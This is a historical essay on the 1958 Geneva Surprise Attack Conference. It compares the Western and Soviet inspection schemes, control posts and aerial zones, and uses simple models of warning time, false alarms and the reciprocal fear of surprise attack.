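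An observer's report is useful only if it reaches his government before the attack. The August planning study, now in the National Security Archive, had a separate section on inspectors' communications, alongside those on bombers, missiles and local attacks. In Geneva, the missile working group called timely communication "the essential ingredient" of missile warning. It reported that the feasibility, reliability and effectiveness of a suitable system had been in dispute throughout the exercise. The group would not support the claim that missile early warning was technically feasible without extensive practical tests of the communication methods.

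The host country is the main obstacle to getting messages out of the base, because it owns the telephone lines and can cut them, and it can jam a radio. In 1958 long-distance radio also depended on short waves that bounced off the upper atmosphere. Solar disturbances could block these for hours at high latitudes, where many of the messages would have to travel.

Headquarters must also know that the observer sent the message, that he sent it just now, and that nobody forced him to. Codes can provide most of this assurance. If the observer and headquarters share a list of code words and use each word only once, an outsider cannot forge a report or resend an old one. A second list, with words that look equally valid to the host, lets the observer signal that he is acting under threat.

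No code helps if the host stops the observer from reporting. The usual answer is to have every post report on a schedule, so that a missing report serves as an alarm. The reports then have to be frequent, and some will go missing by accident. Suppose 100 posts each report every 15 minutes, which makes 9,600 reports a day, and ordinary faults lose one in a thousand. Headquarters would get about ten false alarms a day. If it waited for two missed reports in a row from the same post, and the faults were independent, it would get about one false alarm every hundred days. But a host that cut off a post just after a report could then have nearly 30 minutes before headquarters reacted, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile. The faults would also not be fully independent, because a solar disturbance would silence many posts at once.

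For bombers, the same half hour is a small part of a long flight. This is one reason the communication problem dominated the missile group's memorandum.

### From an air base to a foreign capital

The steps are easiest to follow at a single base. The numbers in this example are invented, but the bomber's flight time is realistic.

Forty long-range bombers are stationed at an air base. On an ordinary day about a dozen fly training missions, eight are under repair and the rest are parked with little fuel on board. A foreign team lives at the base and sends a short coded report every 15 minutes with the number of aircraft present, flying and ready. After some months, headquarters knows the base's normal pattern, including the quiet Sundays and the busy week each spring when the whole unit exercises.

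At six one evening, the base commander cancels the next day's training and recalls crews from leave. The observers mention it, but commanders do this for many reasons. At eight, fuel trucks start filling all the bombers, and mechanics hurriedly reassemble aircraft that were in pieces that morning. At nine, a convoy arrives from the guarded weapons store with its cargo covered, so the observers cannot see what it is carrying. The team leader now sends an alarm code with the latest counts.

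Headquarters compares the message with reports from other bases. Suppose there are twenty bases, and each has a 5% chance of unusual but innocent activity on any given night. At least one base will then look alarming on 64% of nights, so an alarm from one base is weak evidence. If the bases behave independently, five or more will look alarming on the same night only about once a year. Several alarms together are therefore much stronger evidence, unless the country is holding a national exercise, which would set them all off. Headquarters asks for photographs of the forward airfields and sends its own assessment to the capital at ten o'clock.

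The bombers take off at eleven and need ten hours to reach their targets, so they would arrive at nine the next morning. If the fuelling at eight was the first reliable sign, the warning time is thirteen hours, and the government has eleven hours left when it hears the news. Radar that detected the bombers three hours from their targets would not have raised the alarm until six in the morning. The observers therefore give the government eight more hours to disperse its own bombers, put their crews on alert and ask the other government what is going on.

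But the inspection is reciprocal, so when the government fuels and arms its bombers, the other side's observers see the same signs and send the same alarm home. If the first activity was only an exercise, each government now has a report that the other is preparing for war. The system has to carry reassurance as quickly as alarms, and the first government has to let observers watch its crews stand down.

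The same chain of reports would be too slow for missiles. If the crew started fuelling an hour before launch and the missile flew for half an hour, the government would have 90 minutes from the first sign before impact. In the air-base example, the news took two hours to get from the runway to the capital.

### What the papers left out

The Western papers proposed no limits on forces. The missile working group noted that its instructions had ruled out discussing limitations and disarmament, and it recommended studying both in considerable detail before another meeting. It wrote that limitations and the associated disarmament "may be the only answer" if no adequate communication system proved feasible for missile inspection.

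The group also suggested "inhibitors" on activity at launch sites, restrictions that would leave the missiles in place but slow down their use. Resident observers could monitor compliance. The group gave no examples, but one might be a rule that warheads stay in a building some distance from the pad. An observer who saw a warhead leave the building would have clear evidence of a violation before the crew could fire the missile.

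The scientists and officers in the delegation had come to doubt privately that inspection alone would be enough, and Kistiakowsky later described to Eisenhower the sort of limits they favoured. A treaty might cap the number of aircraft in the air at one time, the total number of missiles, or the number of submarines on station. Inspectors would then have ample time to check that forces had fallen to the agreed levels and stayed there. American safety would no longer depend on what Kistiakowsky called split-second warning, because a message that took two hours, or two days, would be fast enough.

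The missile group also said that nobody had adequately considered how full or partial missile inspection would affect American security, or how a ban on nuclear weapons or the proposed inspection zones would affect the missile problem. It added that nobody had studied enough whether governments would accept the proposals or what they would cost.

The system would have needed a considerable staff. One person can work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so keeping a position manned round the clock takes at least four people, and in practice five to allow for leave and illness. A hundred sites with four positions each would need 2,000 observers, and the other side would need a similar number for its own inspections. Both sides would also need interpreters, radio operators, aircrews and people to study the photographs.

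The United States could have answered some of these questions through practical trials without Soviet consent. Killian reminded Eisenhower that the American group in Geneva had proposed setting up a small pilot system in the United States to test its ideas. Kistiakowsky pointed out that everything so far had been done on paper. He suggested a larger effort, in which a task force under the Joint Chiefs would practise monitoring and inspection, hold manoeuvres against various combinations of forces, and develop a doctrine from the results. Eisenhower thoroughly agreed.

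### The Soviet objections

According to Kistiakowsky, Soviet experts found the weak points of the Western proposals at once. He credited a high-powered Soviet group that had worked on disarmament since the end of the Second World War. By contrast, a Western paper on missiles was produced in a few weeks by a group that had wanted one more technical specialist.

The Soviet delegates would not discuss long-range missiles. Kistiakowsky said they called these missiles a special area outside the scope of the meeting, and he had the impression that the missiles were central to Soviet defence planning. The U.S. State Department later wrote that the conference made significant progress on technical issues but that the Soviet Union resisted inspection of its military sites. Since the Western system depended on access to those sites, the objection applied to nearly every part of it.

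Soviet spokesmen publicly treated the papers' subject matter as evidence of bad faith. A Moscow broadcast of 11 November, in the TASS transcripts, cited a Washington *Star* report that the Americans wanted to discuss weapons still in preparation as well as existing ones. The commentator argued that the United States was behind in rocketry and wanted to see the newest Soviet weapons. Another broadcast used the Baltimore *Sun*'s phrase "global puzzle" to suggest that the Americans would insist on a control system too complicated to work. Papers Past's *Conference at Geneva* reports that when the talks recessed on 18 December, Kuznetsov told reporters the West had turned the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack". He said the Western delegations wanted posts on Soviet soil to collect military information.

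Western officials denied the motive, but in private they largely accepted that inspection would reveal military information. In a 1959 paper published by the State Department Office of the Historian, Eisenhower's science advisers wrote that effective inspection "inevitably" gives the inspecting side strategically important information about the location and readiness of forces. Foster told Dulles that Soviet secrecy was "a very valuable military asset" and more than a psychological attitude to the outside world. He said that keeping a missile base secret was equivalent to hardening it against attack.

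Foster's comparison shows why the Soviet objection was a serious one. A missile in the open can survive a first strike if the attacker does not know where it is. Once inspectors have reported its position, the attacker can destroy it and will suffer less retaliation. In the earlier calculation, inspection might lower $p$, the suspicion of an attack, but it would also lower $F$, the loss from striking first. A Soviet government with a small number of unprotected missiles had good reason to worry about the second effect, whatever the Western experts intended.

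The paper on ground forces met less resistance in principle. Foster found that the Soviet experts broadly accepted that an attacker would have to concentrate ground forces before a major surprise attack. Western observers would have been looking for these concentrations. Two retired generals who advised Dulles, Alfred Gruenther and Walter Bedell Smith, did not believe Soviet policymakers really thought this. Given Soviet achievements with missiles, they suspected that the experts were emphasising armies to keep inspectors away from the missiles.

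## What did the Soviet side propose, and where did it draw the zones?

The Soviet delegation set out its scheme in a declaration on 28 November 1958, eighteen days after the conference opened. When the USSR proposed resuming the talks in January, it referred the Americans to this declaration for its position on the substance. The text is Annex 8 of the conference's report, UN document A/4078-S/4145.

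Clemens and Griffiths describe the Soviet proposal as an expansion of Bulganin's 1956 offer of inspection in Europe and of the Rapacki Plan, a Polish proposal for a Central European zone without nuclear weapons. The new part was the detail on control posts. The Soviet government had recommended such posts for three and a half years but had never before specified how many it wanted, how it would divide them between the two sides or who would run them.

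On the opening day, Kuznetsov had called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, an end to bases on foreign soil and cuts in conventional forces. The Soviet declaration asked for less. It made the posts conditional on fewer foreign troops in Europe and no nuclear weapons in either German state.

### Eighty-two control posts

Of the 82 posts, 28 would be on Warsaw Pact territory and 54 on the territory of NATO and the Baghdad Pact, an alliance that linked Britain with Turkey, Iran and Pakistan and was later renamed CENTO. The Soviet Union and the United States would each have six, leaving 22 for the Soviet Union's allies and 48 for America's.

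The posts would be at railway junctions, major ports and main roads. In 1956 Bulganin had said their purpose was to ensure that "no dangerous concentration of armed forces and arms takes place", in the translation NATO circulated. An officer at a junction could count troop trains, note their direction and see whether they carried tanks, guns or fuel.

Some places are much better for observation posts than others. Soviet railways use a wider track than Polish ones, so a train taking troops from the Soviet Union to East Germany had to stop near the Soviet-Polish frontier while workers changed its wheels or moved the load to other wagons. A few posts along that frontier could have watched most of the military rail traffic. On the Western side, heavy American reinforcements came by sea, and officers at Bremerhaven or Antwerp would have seen the tanks coming off the ships. In either place, observers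 would need to report how traffic differed from normal, such as twelve military trains in a night at a junction that usually has two.

Each post would have three or four officers from each side, and the host country would supply the chief and the support staff. The whole network would have needed between 492 and 656 officers, about half of them serving on the other alliance's territory. Three or four foreign officers could barely keep one of them on watch around the clock.

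A local chief would have made it easier to deal with the railway management and the police, but he could also have held up an inconvenient message or found a reason to keep a foreign officer off the platform. The CIA analysts had predicted in September that the Soviet delegates would defend fixed posts as adequate and keep any promise of mobility vague, although an officer who could not leave his junction would see only what came through it.

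The list of sites still left out airfields, which the Soviet government had been putting off to a later stage since 1957. In an October memorandum, the CIA analysts predicted that the omission would be hard to defend in public, since the Soviet delegates would be stressing railways and ports while ignoring bombers and missiles. They expected the delegates to leave airfields out anyway, partly because Soviet strategists believed that large armies would fight even in a general nuclear war.

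### Measuring the European belt

The Soviet side proposed aerial photography in Europe up to 800 kilometres east and west of the line between the two alliances, the same distance it had used in 1956. On the day the conference opened, a Moscow commentator said this zone held the main forces of both alliances, according to the TASS transcripts.

The clearest part of the line runs from the Baltic coast near Lübeck to neutral Austria, following the border between the two German states and then the border between Bavaria and Czechoslovakia. The table gives approximate straight-line distances from the nearest point on that stretch.

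| Place | Significance in 1958 | Distance from the line | Inside 800 km? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn | West German capital | 200 km | Yes |
| Paris | French capital, NATO headquarters | 580 km | Yes |
| Feltwell, Norfolk | British base receiving Thor nuclear missiles | 650 km | Yes |
| London | British capital | 700 km | Yes |
| Zaragoza, Spain | American bomber base | 1,300 km | No |
| Sidi Slimane, Morocco | American bomber base | 2,200 km | No |
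| Prague | Czechoslovak capital | 140 km | Yes |
| Budapest | Hungarian capital | 410 km | Yes |
| Warsaw | Polish capital | 640 km | Yes |
| Lviv | City in Soviet Ukraine | 750 km | Barely |
| Moscow | Soviet capital | 1,700 km | No |
| Plesetsk | Soviet intercontinental missile base under construction | 2,000 km | No |
| Engels, on the Volga | Soviet long-range bomber base | 2,300 km | No |
| Tyuratam, Kazakhstan | Soviet missile test range | 3,700 km | No |

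The belt would have run from about Oxfordshire to the western edge of Soviet Ukraine, roughly the area NATO's analysts had described in 1956.

The exchange was fairly even for armies, since the Soviet divisions in East Germany and the American, British and French forces facing them were all well inside the belt. But it favoured the Soviet Union on nuclear forces. Soviet aircraft could have photographed the missiles at Feltwell, the American bomber bases in East Anglia and most of the airfields used by Britain's nuclear bombers. The Soviet Union had put very little of its own territory into the belt, so Western aircraft would have seen none of the Soviet bases in the table. The belt also left out the American bases in Spain and Morocco, which must have mattered to a Soviet government worried about American bombers.

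Whether Lviv falls within the 800-kilometre limit depends on how the distance is measured. It is about 750 kilometres from the nearest point on the line, where Bavaria, Czechoslovakia and Austria meet, but about 830 kilometres from the Bavarian border measured due west. Oslo and Rome are each within 800 kilometres of an end of the line, but Oslo lies to the north and Rome to the south, and the offer measured only east and west.

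NATO's analysts had noticed similar gaps in the 1956 wording. Whether the belt included Romania and Bulgaria depended on where the line ran in the south. If it followed Bulgaria's borders with Greece and Turkey, for example, all of Bulgaria would be included. The analysts also wondered whether "the area of Europe where forces" of the two alliances "are stationed" meant only places with foreign troops. At the time, the Soviet Union acknowledged having troops in East Germany, Poland, Hungary and Romania, so on that reading Czechoslovakia could have been excluded while almost all of Western Europe was included.

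### Siberia, the American West and Japan

A second zone, for aerial photography only, would cover eastern Siberia and the western half of the United States. The CIA analysts described an earlier version as taking equal areas from each country. The American part was of greater military interest. It contained Boeing's factories in Seattle, the Nevada nuclear test site and, in California, the Lockheed and Convair plants and Vandenberg Air Force Base, where the Air Force was preparing its first operational intercontinental missiles. Eastern Siberia had forward airfields from which bombers could cross the Arctic, but much less industry.

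American officials would still have learned a good deal, because they knew so little about eastern Siberia. The larger difficulty was that Moscow, the Urals, Engels, Plesetsk and Tyuratam all lay in the gap between the two zones. The zones also left out Washington and the bomber bases in New England, but the Soviet government could find those without an inspection agreement.

In November the Soviet side added Iran, Japan and Okinawa, a Japanese island under American administration with a large American air base. This partly answered a Soviet complaint from the previous year, when, according to *West's Plan on Arms*, Zorin asked why the Western zones left out bases in Africa, Japan and Pakistan. The Soviet zones now included Japan, and Baghdad Pact territory would have control posts. But all three additions were on the Western side, and neither Iran nor Japan had a delegation in Geneva. In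 1956 the Soviet government had made aerial photography in Europe subject to the agreement of the states concerned. A similar rule for Asia would have required Iran and Japan to consent as well.

### Why the posts came with conditions

The Soviet declaration treated control posts as of little use unless governments also reduced the concentrations of forces in Central Europe. It therefore called for reducing foreign armies on the territory of European states and keeping "modern types of weapons of mass destruction" out of both parts of Germany.

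There was a reasonable military argument for this. An officer posted at a junction would notice troops on their way to the front, but some twenty Soviet divisions were already in East Germany and could have driven from their barracks to the border without passing through a Polish railway station. The same was true of the Western divisions on the other side. If most of the foreign troops went home, an attacker would first have to bring them back past the posts, which would take days or weeks.

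Nuclear weapons in Germany were a more serious case of the same problem. An aircraft or short-range missile based there could hit a target in Eastern Europe within minutes, and observers at ports and on roads would not have seen the preparations. Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, had come close to this reasoning in July, so he and the Soviet diplomats agreed on more than their governments' public positions suggested.

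The argument did not settle which cuts would be fair. American troops leaving Germany would go home across an ocean and Soviet troops only across Poland, so an equal percentage cut would have left the Soviet army much better placed to return. In 1956 the Soviet government had proposed that the four powers cut their forces in Germany by a third within a year. NATO's analysts suspected that it expected a refusal, which would let it tell its allies that Soviet troops had to stay. The suspicion was natural a month after the invasion of Hungary. It fits less well with the Soviet withdrawal from Romania in the summer of 1958, although Romania was far from the main front and had no border with a NATO country.

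The nuclear condition would also have affected the two sides unequally. It would have barred Soviet nuclear weapons from East Germany, but the Soviet Union could have kept them in Poland or at home. NATO relied on nuclear weapons to make up for its smaller armies, and many of those weapons were in West Germany. The CIA analysts thought the Soviet government wanted a nuclear ban in Central Europe to reduce American power there and prevent West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. They also expected Soviet negotiators to use the regional ban to argue that wider inspection required a general nuclear ban.

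### Two versions of the Rapacki Plan

Adam Rapacki, the Polish foreign minister, had proposed a broader nuclear ban in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 2 October 1957. Poland set it out again in diplomatic notes in February 1958. The zone would consist of Poland, Czechoslovakia and the two German states. Nobody could make or store nuclear weapons there or use them against targets there. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France would guarantee the arrangement, with inspectors on the ground and in the air. The plan left both alliances in place and did not require troop reductions.

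According to Clemens and Griffiths, the Soviet government encouraged and endorsed such proposals from its allies, though Polish and Soviet motives may have differed. Romania had suggested a nuclear-free zone in the Balkans the month before. In December 1957 Bulganin backed the Polish plan in letters to all UN members. He also wanted foreign troops to leave the zone, European states to sign a security pact, and all nuclear testing to stop at the start of 1958.

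Eisenhower replied to Bulganin on 12 January 1958. He objected that the zone did not address the main problem, the production of nuclear weapons in the Soviet Union and the United States, though he did not reject it outright. He also cited Bulganin's own statement that modern weapons knew no geographical limit to argue that clearing them from a small area would have little significance.

On 3 May the American ambassador in Warsaw, Jacob Beam, formally rejected the plan. He argued that it depended on the good intentions of countries outside the zone and provided no "balanced and equitable limitations of military capabilities". It would also perpetuate the division of Germany, which the American government considered a basic cause of tension in Europe.

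The objection about range was correct, since a missile fired from the Soviet Union could destroy a nuclear-free Frankfurt. But moving weapons back from the line would have allowed more time for a decision and made local commanders less tempted to use them before an advancing army overran them. Beam's point about balance was harder to answer, because under the first version NATO would have given up its nuclear weapons in West Germany while the Soviet Union kept its larger army in East Germany.

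Rapacki presented a revised plan in Warsaw on 4 November 1958, six days before the Geneva conference opened, saying he wanted to meet Western objections. The first stage was a freeze on the nuclear weapons already in the zone. In the second, governments would reduce conventional forces and remove all nuclear weapons at the same time. Inspectors would check both stages.

Clemens and Griffiths think some analysts exaggerated how new this was, since the Soviet government had called for both nuclear-free zones and troop withdrawals in 1957 and earlier in 1958. The timing was still an improvement from the Western point of view, because NATO would not have had to remove its nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union began to reduce its army. The revised plan did not address the complaint about a divided Germany, and could hardly have done so, because both versions assumed that two German states would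 take part.

The declaration of 28 November borrowed parts of the Rapacki Plan. It called for a ban on nuclear weapons in the two German states, but not in Poland and Czechoslovakia, and combined the ban with troop cuts, as the second version of Rapacki's plan did.

### The Berlin demands of November 1958

Khrushchev made Western governments even less willing to discuss Germany in Geneva when he announced on 10 November, the day the conference opened, that the occupation of Germany had to end. He was referring above all to West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, which American, British and French troops occupied under agreements from the end of the war.

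On 27 November the Soviet government sent the Western powers a note proposing that West Berlin become a demilitarised free city. It gave them six months to negotiate. If they would not agree to a German peace treaty, the Soviet Union would sign one with East Germany alone and treat any attack on East Germany as an attack on itself. The East German government, which Western governments did not recognise, would then control the roads and railways to West Berlin.

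The Soviet delegation submitted its declaration in Geneva the next day. The proposal to reduce foreign troops in Europe now looked like the military half of a campaign to get Western troops out of Berlin and then out of Germany. Clemens and Griffiths take much the same view, describing the zones, the revised Rapacki Plan and the Berlin note as parts of one "orchestrated campaign". In their account, its aims ranged from the barely possible, such as Western acceptance of the governments in Eastern Europe, to the utopian, such as a complete NATO withdrawal from German soil.

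The coordination may have been looser than that phrase suggests. The Soviet government had wanted control posts since 1955 and a European zone since 1956, long before it threatened Berlin. Clemens and Griffiths themselves trace the interest in frontier zones to the first Soviet peace treaties, some of which limited soldiers and weapons near the border. But a Western minister reading both documents in the same week had little reason to treat them separately. The Western governments rejected the Berlin demands. The Soviet government later relaxed the deadline but kept offering variations on the free city and the Rapacki Plan through September 1959.

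### A nuclear-armed West Germany

The Soviet Union had reason to fear a rearmed West Germany. West Germany had joined NATO in 1955, and the alliance planned a West German army of half a million men. In March 1958 the West German parliament voted to equip it with the most modern weapons, which in practice meant aircraft and missiles able to carry nuclear warheads. The West German government answered that it had renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons in 1954 and that the warheads would stay in American hands. This did little to reassure the Soviet government, because the pledge covered only manufacture and a future American government might hand over the warheads.

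Soviet leaders also remembered the surprise attack of June 1941, when Germany invaded with some three million men it had spent months assembling along the frontier. Control posts were designed to detect that kind of build-up. The CIA analysts were unsure whether Soviet officials really saw invasion as the surprise attack to guard against or only pretended to. After 1941, it was at least a reasonable belief about Germany.

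Soviet leaders also argued that a local war in Europe would not stay local. The CIA (1958) noted in a June study of Soviet propaganda that Khrushchev first attacked the theory of limited nuclear war in November 1957 and that Bulganin developed the argument a month later. On that view, watching armies in Central Europe was also a way to prevent a nuclear war. Clemens and Griffiths conclude that the Soviet scheme was better suited to the danger of a local war escalating than to that of a nuclear attack without warning.

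Bernhard Bechhoefer judged that the Soviet Union was "willing to pay a price, though not a high one" in access to its territory, in return for some assurance about German nuclear weapons. That access included the six posts on Soviet soil and the zone in eastern Siberia. The Western governments did not want any deal that included West Germany's defences.

### American bombers and the last stage

The other Soviet grievance concerned American bombers. According to the same CIA study, the day after Khrushchev first attacked the idea of limited war, he warned that Strategic Air Command flights could start a war by accident. This was a standard theme by the time the experts met in Geneva. The Moscow commentator described American aircraft carrying hydrogen bombs towards the Soviet frontier, over Western Europe and the Arctic, and asked what one irresponsible airman or a technical fault might cause.

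He added that an atomic bomb had already fallen from an American aircraft onto the United States and had failed to explode only by chance. He was probably referring to an accident at Mars Bluff, South Carolina, in March 1958. The bomb's conventional explosive went off and wrecked a house, but a nuclear explosion was impossible because the crew had not fitted the nuclear core. The accident still gave some grounds for the commentator's general worry, even though he had the details wrong.

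The CIA analysts expected more arguments of this kind in Geneva, for example that a government might mistake the accidental explosion of its own bomb for an enemy attack, or feel compelled to respond to a mass flight towards its airspace. A Soviet military article that the CIA (1977) translated also lists bomber flights, misread radar signals and intrusions by American spy planes as ways in which war might begin through miscalculation. Its author considered this one of the likely forms of surprise attack. The complaint is therefore harder to dismiss as propaganda, even if Soviet diplomats also used it that way.

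The Soviet control posts offered little help with this problem. Foreign officers at an American bomber base could have told their government that a mass take-off was an exercise and that the aircraft had turned back, but the Soviet government could hardly ask for such observers while refusing them at its own bases. It wanted the flights to stop. That would have ended the danger of a stray bomber, but it would also have left American aircraft on the ground, where a first strike could destroy them.

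Like Gromyko in September, the Moscow commentator said that flights over the whole of both countries should wait until the final stage of disarmament, after the abolition of nuclear weapons. By then, he said, there would be "real trust" between governments. He considered the proposal unrealistic until that stage.

This order was prudent from the Soviet side, because photographs of an armed country show an enemy where to aim. The Western governments could not accept it, because it meant giving up their nuclear weapons before they could look for hidden Soviet ones. The Soviet government had admitted in 1955 that no inspector could be sure of finding such weapons. Kuznetsov told reporters on 18 December that the West had taken a completely negative position, according to Papers Past.

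## Would either scheme have given warning of an attack?

On 15 August 1958, three months before the conference opened, the American Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack finished its report. Attached was a technical study by a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee. The panel concluded that agreements under which each side would only observe the other and report what it saw would give "very inadequate protection against massive surprise attack, particularly by missiles".

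The panel expected inspectors to find some evidence of a coming bomber attack and of general preparations for war. It thought they would be more useful against local or conventional attacks, and against a war that began because one government misread the other. It saw some value in even a little inspection but did not expect unlimited inspection to be decisive. The panel's view fitted neither side's position in Geneva. The Soviet government maintained that studying surprise attack without disarmament was useless, while the Western delegations spent more than five weeks on inspection systems that American scientists already expected to do badly against missiles.

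The working group thought inspection under an agreement could not begin before late 1960, so the inspectors would be watching the forces of 1960 to 1963 and later, including missiles that neither side had yet deployed in large numbers.

### Hours for a bomber, minutes for a missile

Part of the warning time is gone before a government can act, because observers have to report what they see and leaders have to decide what to do. Let $L$ be the time between the first reliable sign of preparations and the launch, $D$ the distance to the target and $v$ the weapon's average speed. If reporting takes $r$ and deciding takes $d$, the time left for action is

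$$T = L + \frac{D}{v} - r - d$$

The table compares weapons travelling 8,000 kilometres, with all figures in minutes. The assumed average speeds are 800 kilometres an hour for a bomber and 16,000 for a missile. The preparation, reporting and decision times are also assumptions.

| | Bomber | Missile fuelled just before launch | Missile kept ready to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible preparation | 180 | 60 | 0 |
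| Flight | 600 | 30 | 30 |
| Warning time | 780 | 90 | 30 |
| Time left if reporting and deciding take 120 minutes | 660 | −30 | −90 |
| Time left if they take 20 minutes | 760 | 70 | 10 |

A negative figure means the missile lands before the government has made a decision. For a missile kept ready, the first sign is the launch itself, and the table assumes an observer at the site sees it.

Even the slow system leaves eleven hours of warning before a bomber attack. If crews have to fuel the missile before launch, the slow system's report arrives too late, but the faster system gives more than an hour of useful warning. If the missile is kept ready, ten minutes of warning might not be enough to get the defender's bombers off the ground.

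Wohlstetter wrote that solid-fuelled missiles such as Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris would be important parts of the American force in the 1960s. If the Soviet Union built similar weapons, observers at a launch site would no longer be able to watch for fuelling. The working group expected signs of an enemy's intentions to become "increasingly ambiguous" in the missile age.

Decisions may also take longer when the response is a missile. A government can launch bombers on a doubtful alarm and call them back, but it has no safe way to recall a missile. Wohlstetter argued that leaders would therefore want much clearer evidence before firing one. If two allies controlled the missile jointly, they might disagree about the evidence.

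### What each plan would have caught

The Western system would have worked best against bombers, provided observers lived at the right airfields. Photography alone would have been much weaker. An aircraft photographing each base once a day at a random hour would have had a one in eight chance of arriving during a three-hour preparation for take-off, and a one in 24 chance of catching a missile crew during an hour of fuelling. Those odds assume daylight and clear skies, and the film would still have had to reach an analyst.

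In the Security Council debates of May 1958, the United States told the Soviet government that if it really feared surprise attack, it should accept Open Skies. Wohlstetter called this an absurdity. Photographs could help check an exchange of information about bases and show where to put observation posts, but a camera at 40,000 feet could not reveal what a missile crew meant to do or where a training flight would end up.

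Inspection limited to zones would have given even less warning. The working group found that zones had "very limited value" for warning of a massive attack, although they might help against a local attack, give inspectors practice and build some confidence. An Arctic zone with radar stations could have given useful warning of bombers. Aircraft flying north from Engels, on the Volga, would have reached the Arctic Circle a little over two hours after take-off, with most of their flight still ahead. Missiles, however, would have crossed the zone in minutes, far above any aircraft.

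The Soviet plan would have given the United States almost no warning of a nuclear attack, because it included no posts at airfields and no photography of the main Soviet bomber and missile bases. It would not have given the Soviet Union much warning either. Soviet aircraft could have photographed American bases in Britain and the western United States, but nobody would have been stationed there to see the crews getting ready.

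The plan looks much better against an army. Suppose the Soviet Union wanted to move ten more divisions into Central Europe, each needing 60 trains. If four frontier crossings could each handle 30 military trains a day, the move would take five days. Officers at the crossings would notice the traffic on the first day, and even if their report took several hours to arrive, more than four days would remain to respond. These numbers are invented, but railways could not have moved an army in an afternoon. The main gap was that the Soviet force already in East Germany could have mounted a smaller but still serious attack.

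Neither plan offered much against missile submarines, which the Western experts had found no way to monitor.

### Why most alarms would have been false

Attacks are very rare, so even an accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 100,000. The system raises the alarm for 99% of real attacks, and it also raises a false alarm on one ordinary day in a thousand. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, one would expect one attack and about 100 false alarms. If $a$ is the daily chance of attack, $s$ the share of attacks that the system detects and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

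$$\frac{sa}{sa + f(1-a)}$$

With these numbers it is about 1%.

A second sign would help a great deal if it were independent of the first. If it appeared before 90% of real attacks and on only 1% of other days, seeing both would raise the chance of an attack to about 47%. But both signs would often have the same cause, such as a large exercise.

The same alarm is more worrying in a crisis. If the daily chance of attack rose to one in a thousand and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, about half of all alarms would be genuine. In the earlier example, striking first began to look better once a government put the chance that it was under attack at one in three, so an alarm it could safely ignore in a quiet year might now lead it to strike first. But a crisis also makes both sides fuel aircraft and recall crews, which produces more false alarms. If these came on one day in fifty, only about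 5% of alarms would be genuine. A government would not know which estimate was closer to the truth.

A government's response to a warning has to be safe even if the warning is false. Wohlstetter defended the American "fail-safe" procedure on these grounds. Bombers launched on an alarm turned back unless they received an order to continue, so a bomber whose radio failed after a false alarm would return home. If bombers instead continued unless recalled, a radio failure could start a war. Suppose 500 bombers took off and each had a one in a thousand chance of missing the recall. The chance that at least one would continue to its target would be 39% for a single false alarm and 92% over five.

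The procedure did not settle what to do if the danger lasted. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling pointed out that many useful precautions are too tiring or expensive to keep up. A government can put extra bombers in the air or ground all civilian flights to make radar easier to read, but only for a while. An attacker could wait until the crews were exhausted and the aircraft had to land. The strain would have been large, since by Wohlstetter's figures American bombers averaged only 31 flying hours a month in 1956, about 4% of the time.

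Schelling proposed using those few days to negotiate emergency limits that would let both sides stand down. The government would need to work out beforehand what to ask for and how to verify it. The Geneva experts might usefully have drafted such a proposal, but American instructions ruled out discussing limits.

### When one side's caution frightens the other

A warning system can also make the other side feel less safe. Schelling illustrated the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

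In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether this could happen to two rational players, and the later book contains the mathematics. Give peace a value of 1 and a war in which both attack at once a value of 0. A successful surprise attack is worth $h$ to the attacker and $-h$ to the victim. Let $P$ be the known chance that the other side will attack even when it has no good reason to, perhaps through a mistake. Waiting is then worth $(1-P) - Ph$ and attacking is worth $(1-P)h$, so waiting is better as long as

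$$P < 1 - h$$

If $h$ is 0.5, each side can tolerate any risk below one half. Schelling found that within this model the fears do not gradually build on each other. If both risks are below the limit, both sides plan to wait. If either is above it, both attack, because the side facing the greater risk will strike and the other side knows this.

He did get a gradual build-up when he gave each side an imperfect warning system. A government that fears attack can act on weaker evidence, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival sees that greater danger and may make its own system more sensitive. Both sides end up worse off, even though each adjustment can be sensible for the side that makes it.

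In Schelling's symmetrical case, both sides would do better to scrap their warning systems, as long as a successful surprise attack is worth less to them than peace. The two sides have identical systems, the same chance $A$ of attacking for some reason other than a false alarm, and the same chance $B$ of attacking because of one. Each side's possible gain from surprise cancels its possible loss, so the value of the situation to each is the chance that neither attacks, $(1-A)^2(1-B)^2$. If $A$ is 1% and $B$ is 2%, this is about 0.94. Without warning systems, $B$ is zero and the value rises to 0.98.

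Schelling did not propose that governments scrap their radar because of this argument, and none was going to. Real forces were not symmetrical, and an agreement about warning systems would be hard to enforce because the most important part is the rule for interpreting an alarm, which the other side cannot see. He suggested that a richer country might instead pay to improve its rival's warning system, so that the rival could detect more attacks without making more mistakes. This reasoning suggests that the United States had an interest at Geneva in the quality of Soviet warning, although American officials had mostly asked how much warning their own country would get.

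### Kistiakowsky's second thoughts

Kistiakowsky met Eisenhower on 12 January 1959. According to the memorandum published by the U.S. State Department's Office of the Historian, Kistiakowsky said he had become more and more worried about inspection as the conference went on, even while his delegation was submitting papers in favour of it.

He feared inspectors would reveal where American striking forces were, how ready they were and how well the United States had protected them. If the system then failed to give warning, the Soviet Union would have gained a great net advantage. He thought ballistic missiles and supersonic aircraft made this danger especially serious.

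This was close to the Soviet objection to Western inspection. Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 missiles and its enemy knows where 70 of them are. If the enemy can destroy 90% of the missiles it can locate, 37 will survive. If inspectors reveal where the other 30 are, only 10 will survive. Inspection would then have reduced the force left to retaliate by almost three quarters.

The Soviet Union already knew where most American bomber bases were, so the greater danger was that inspectors would reveal the bombers' condition. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once put a very large share of America's B-36 bombers out of action. Soviet leaders might have known that such damage occurred, but resident inspectors could have reported it to them the same day.

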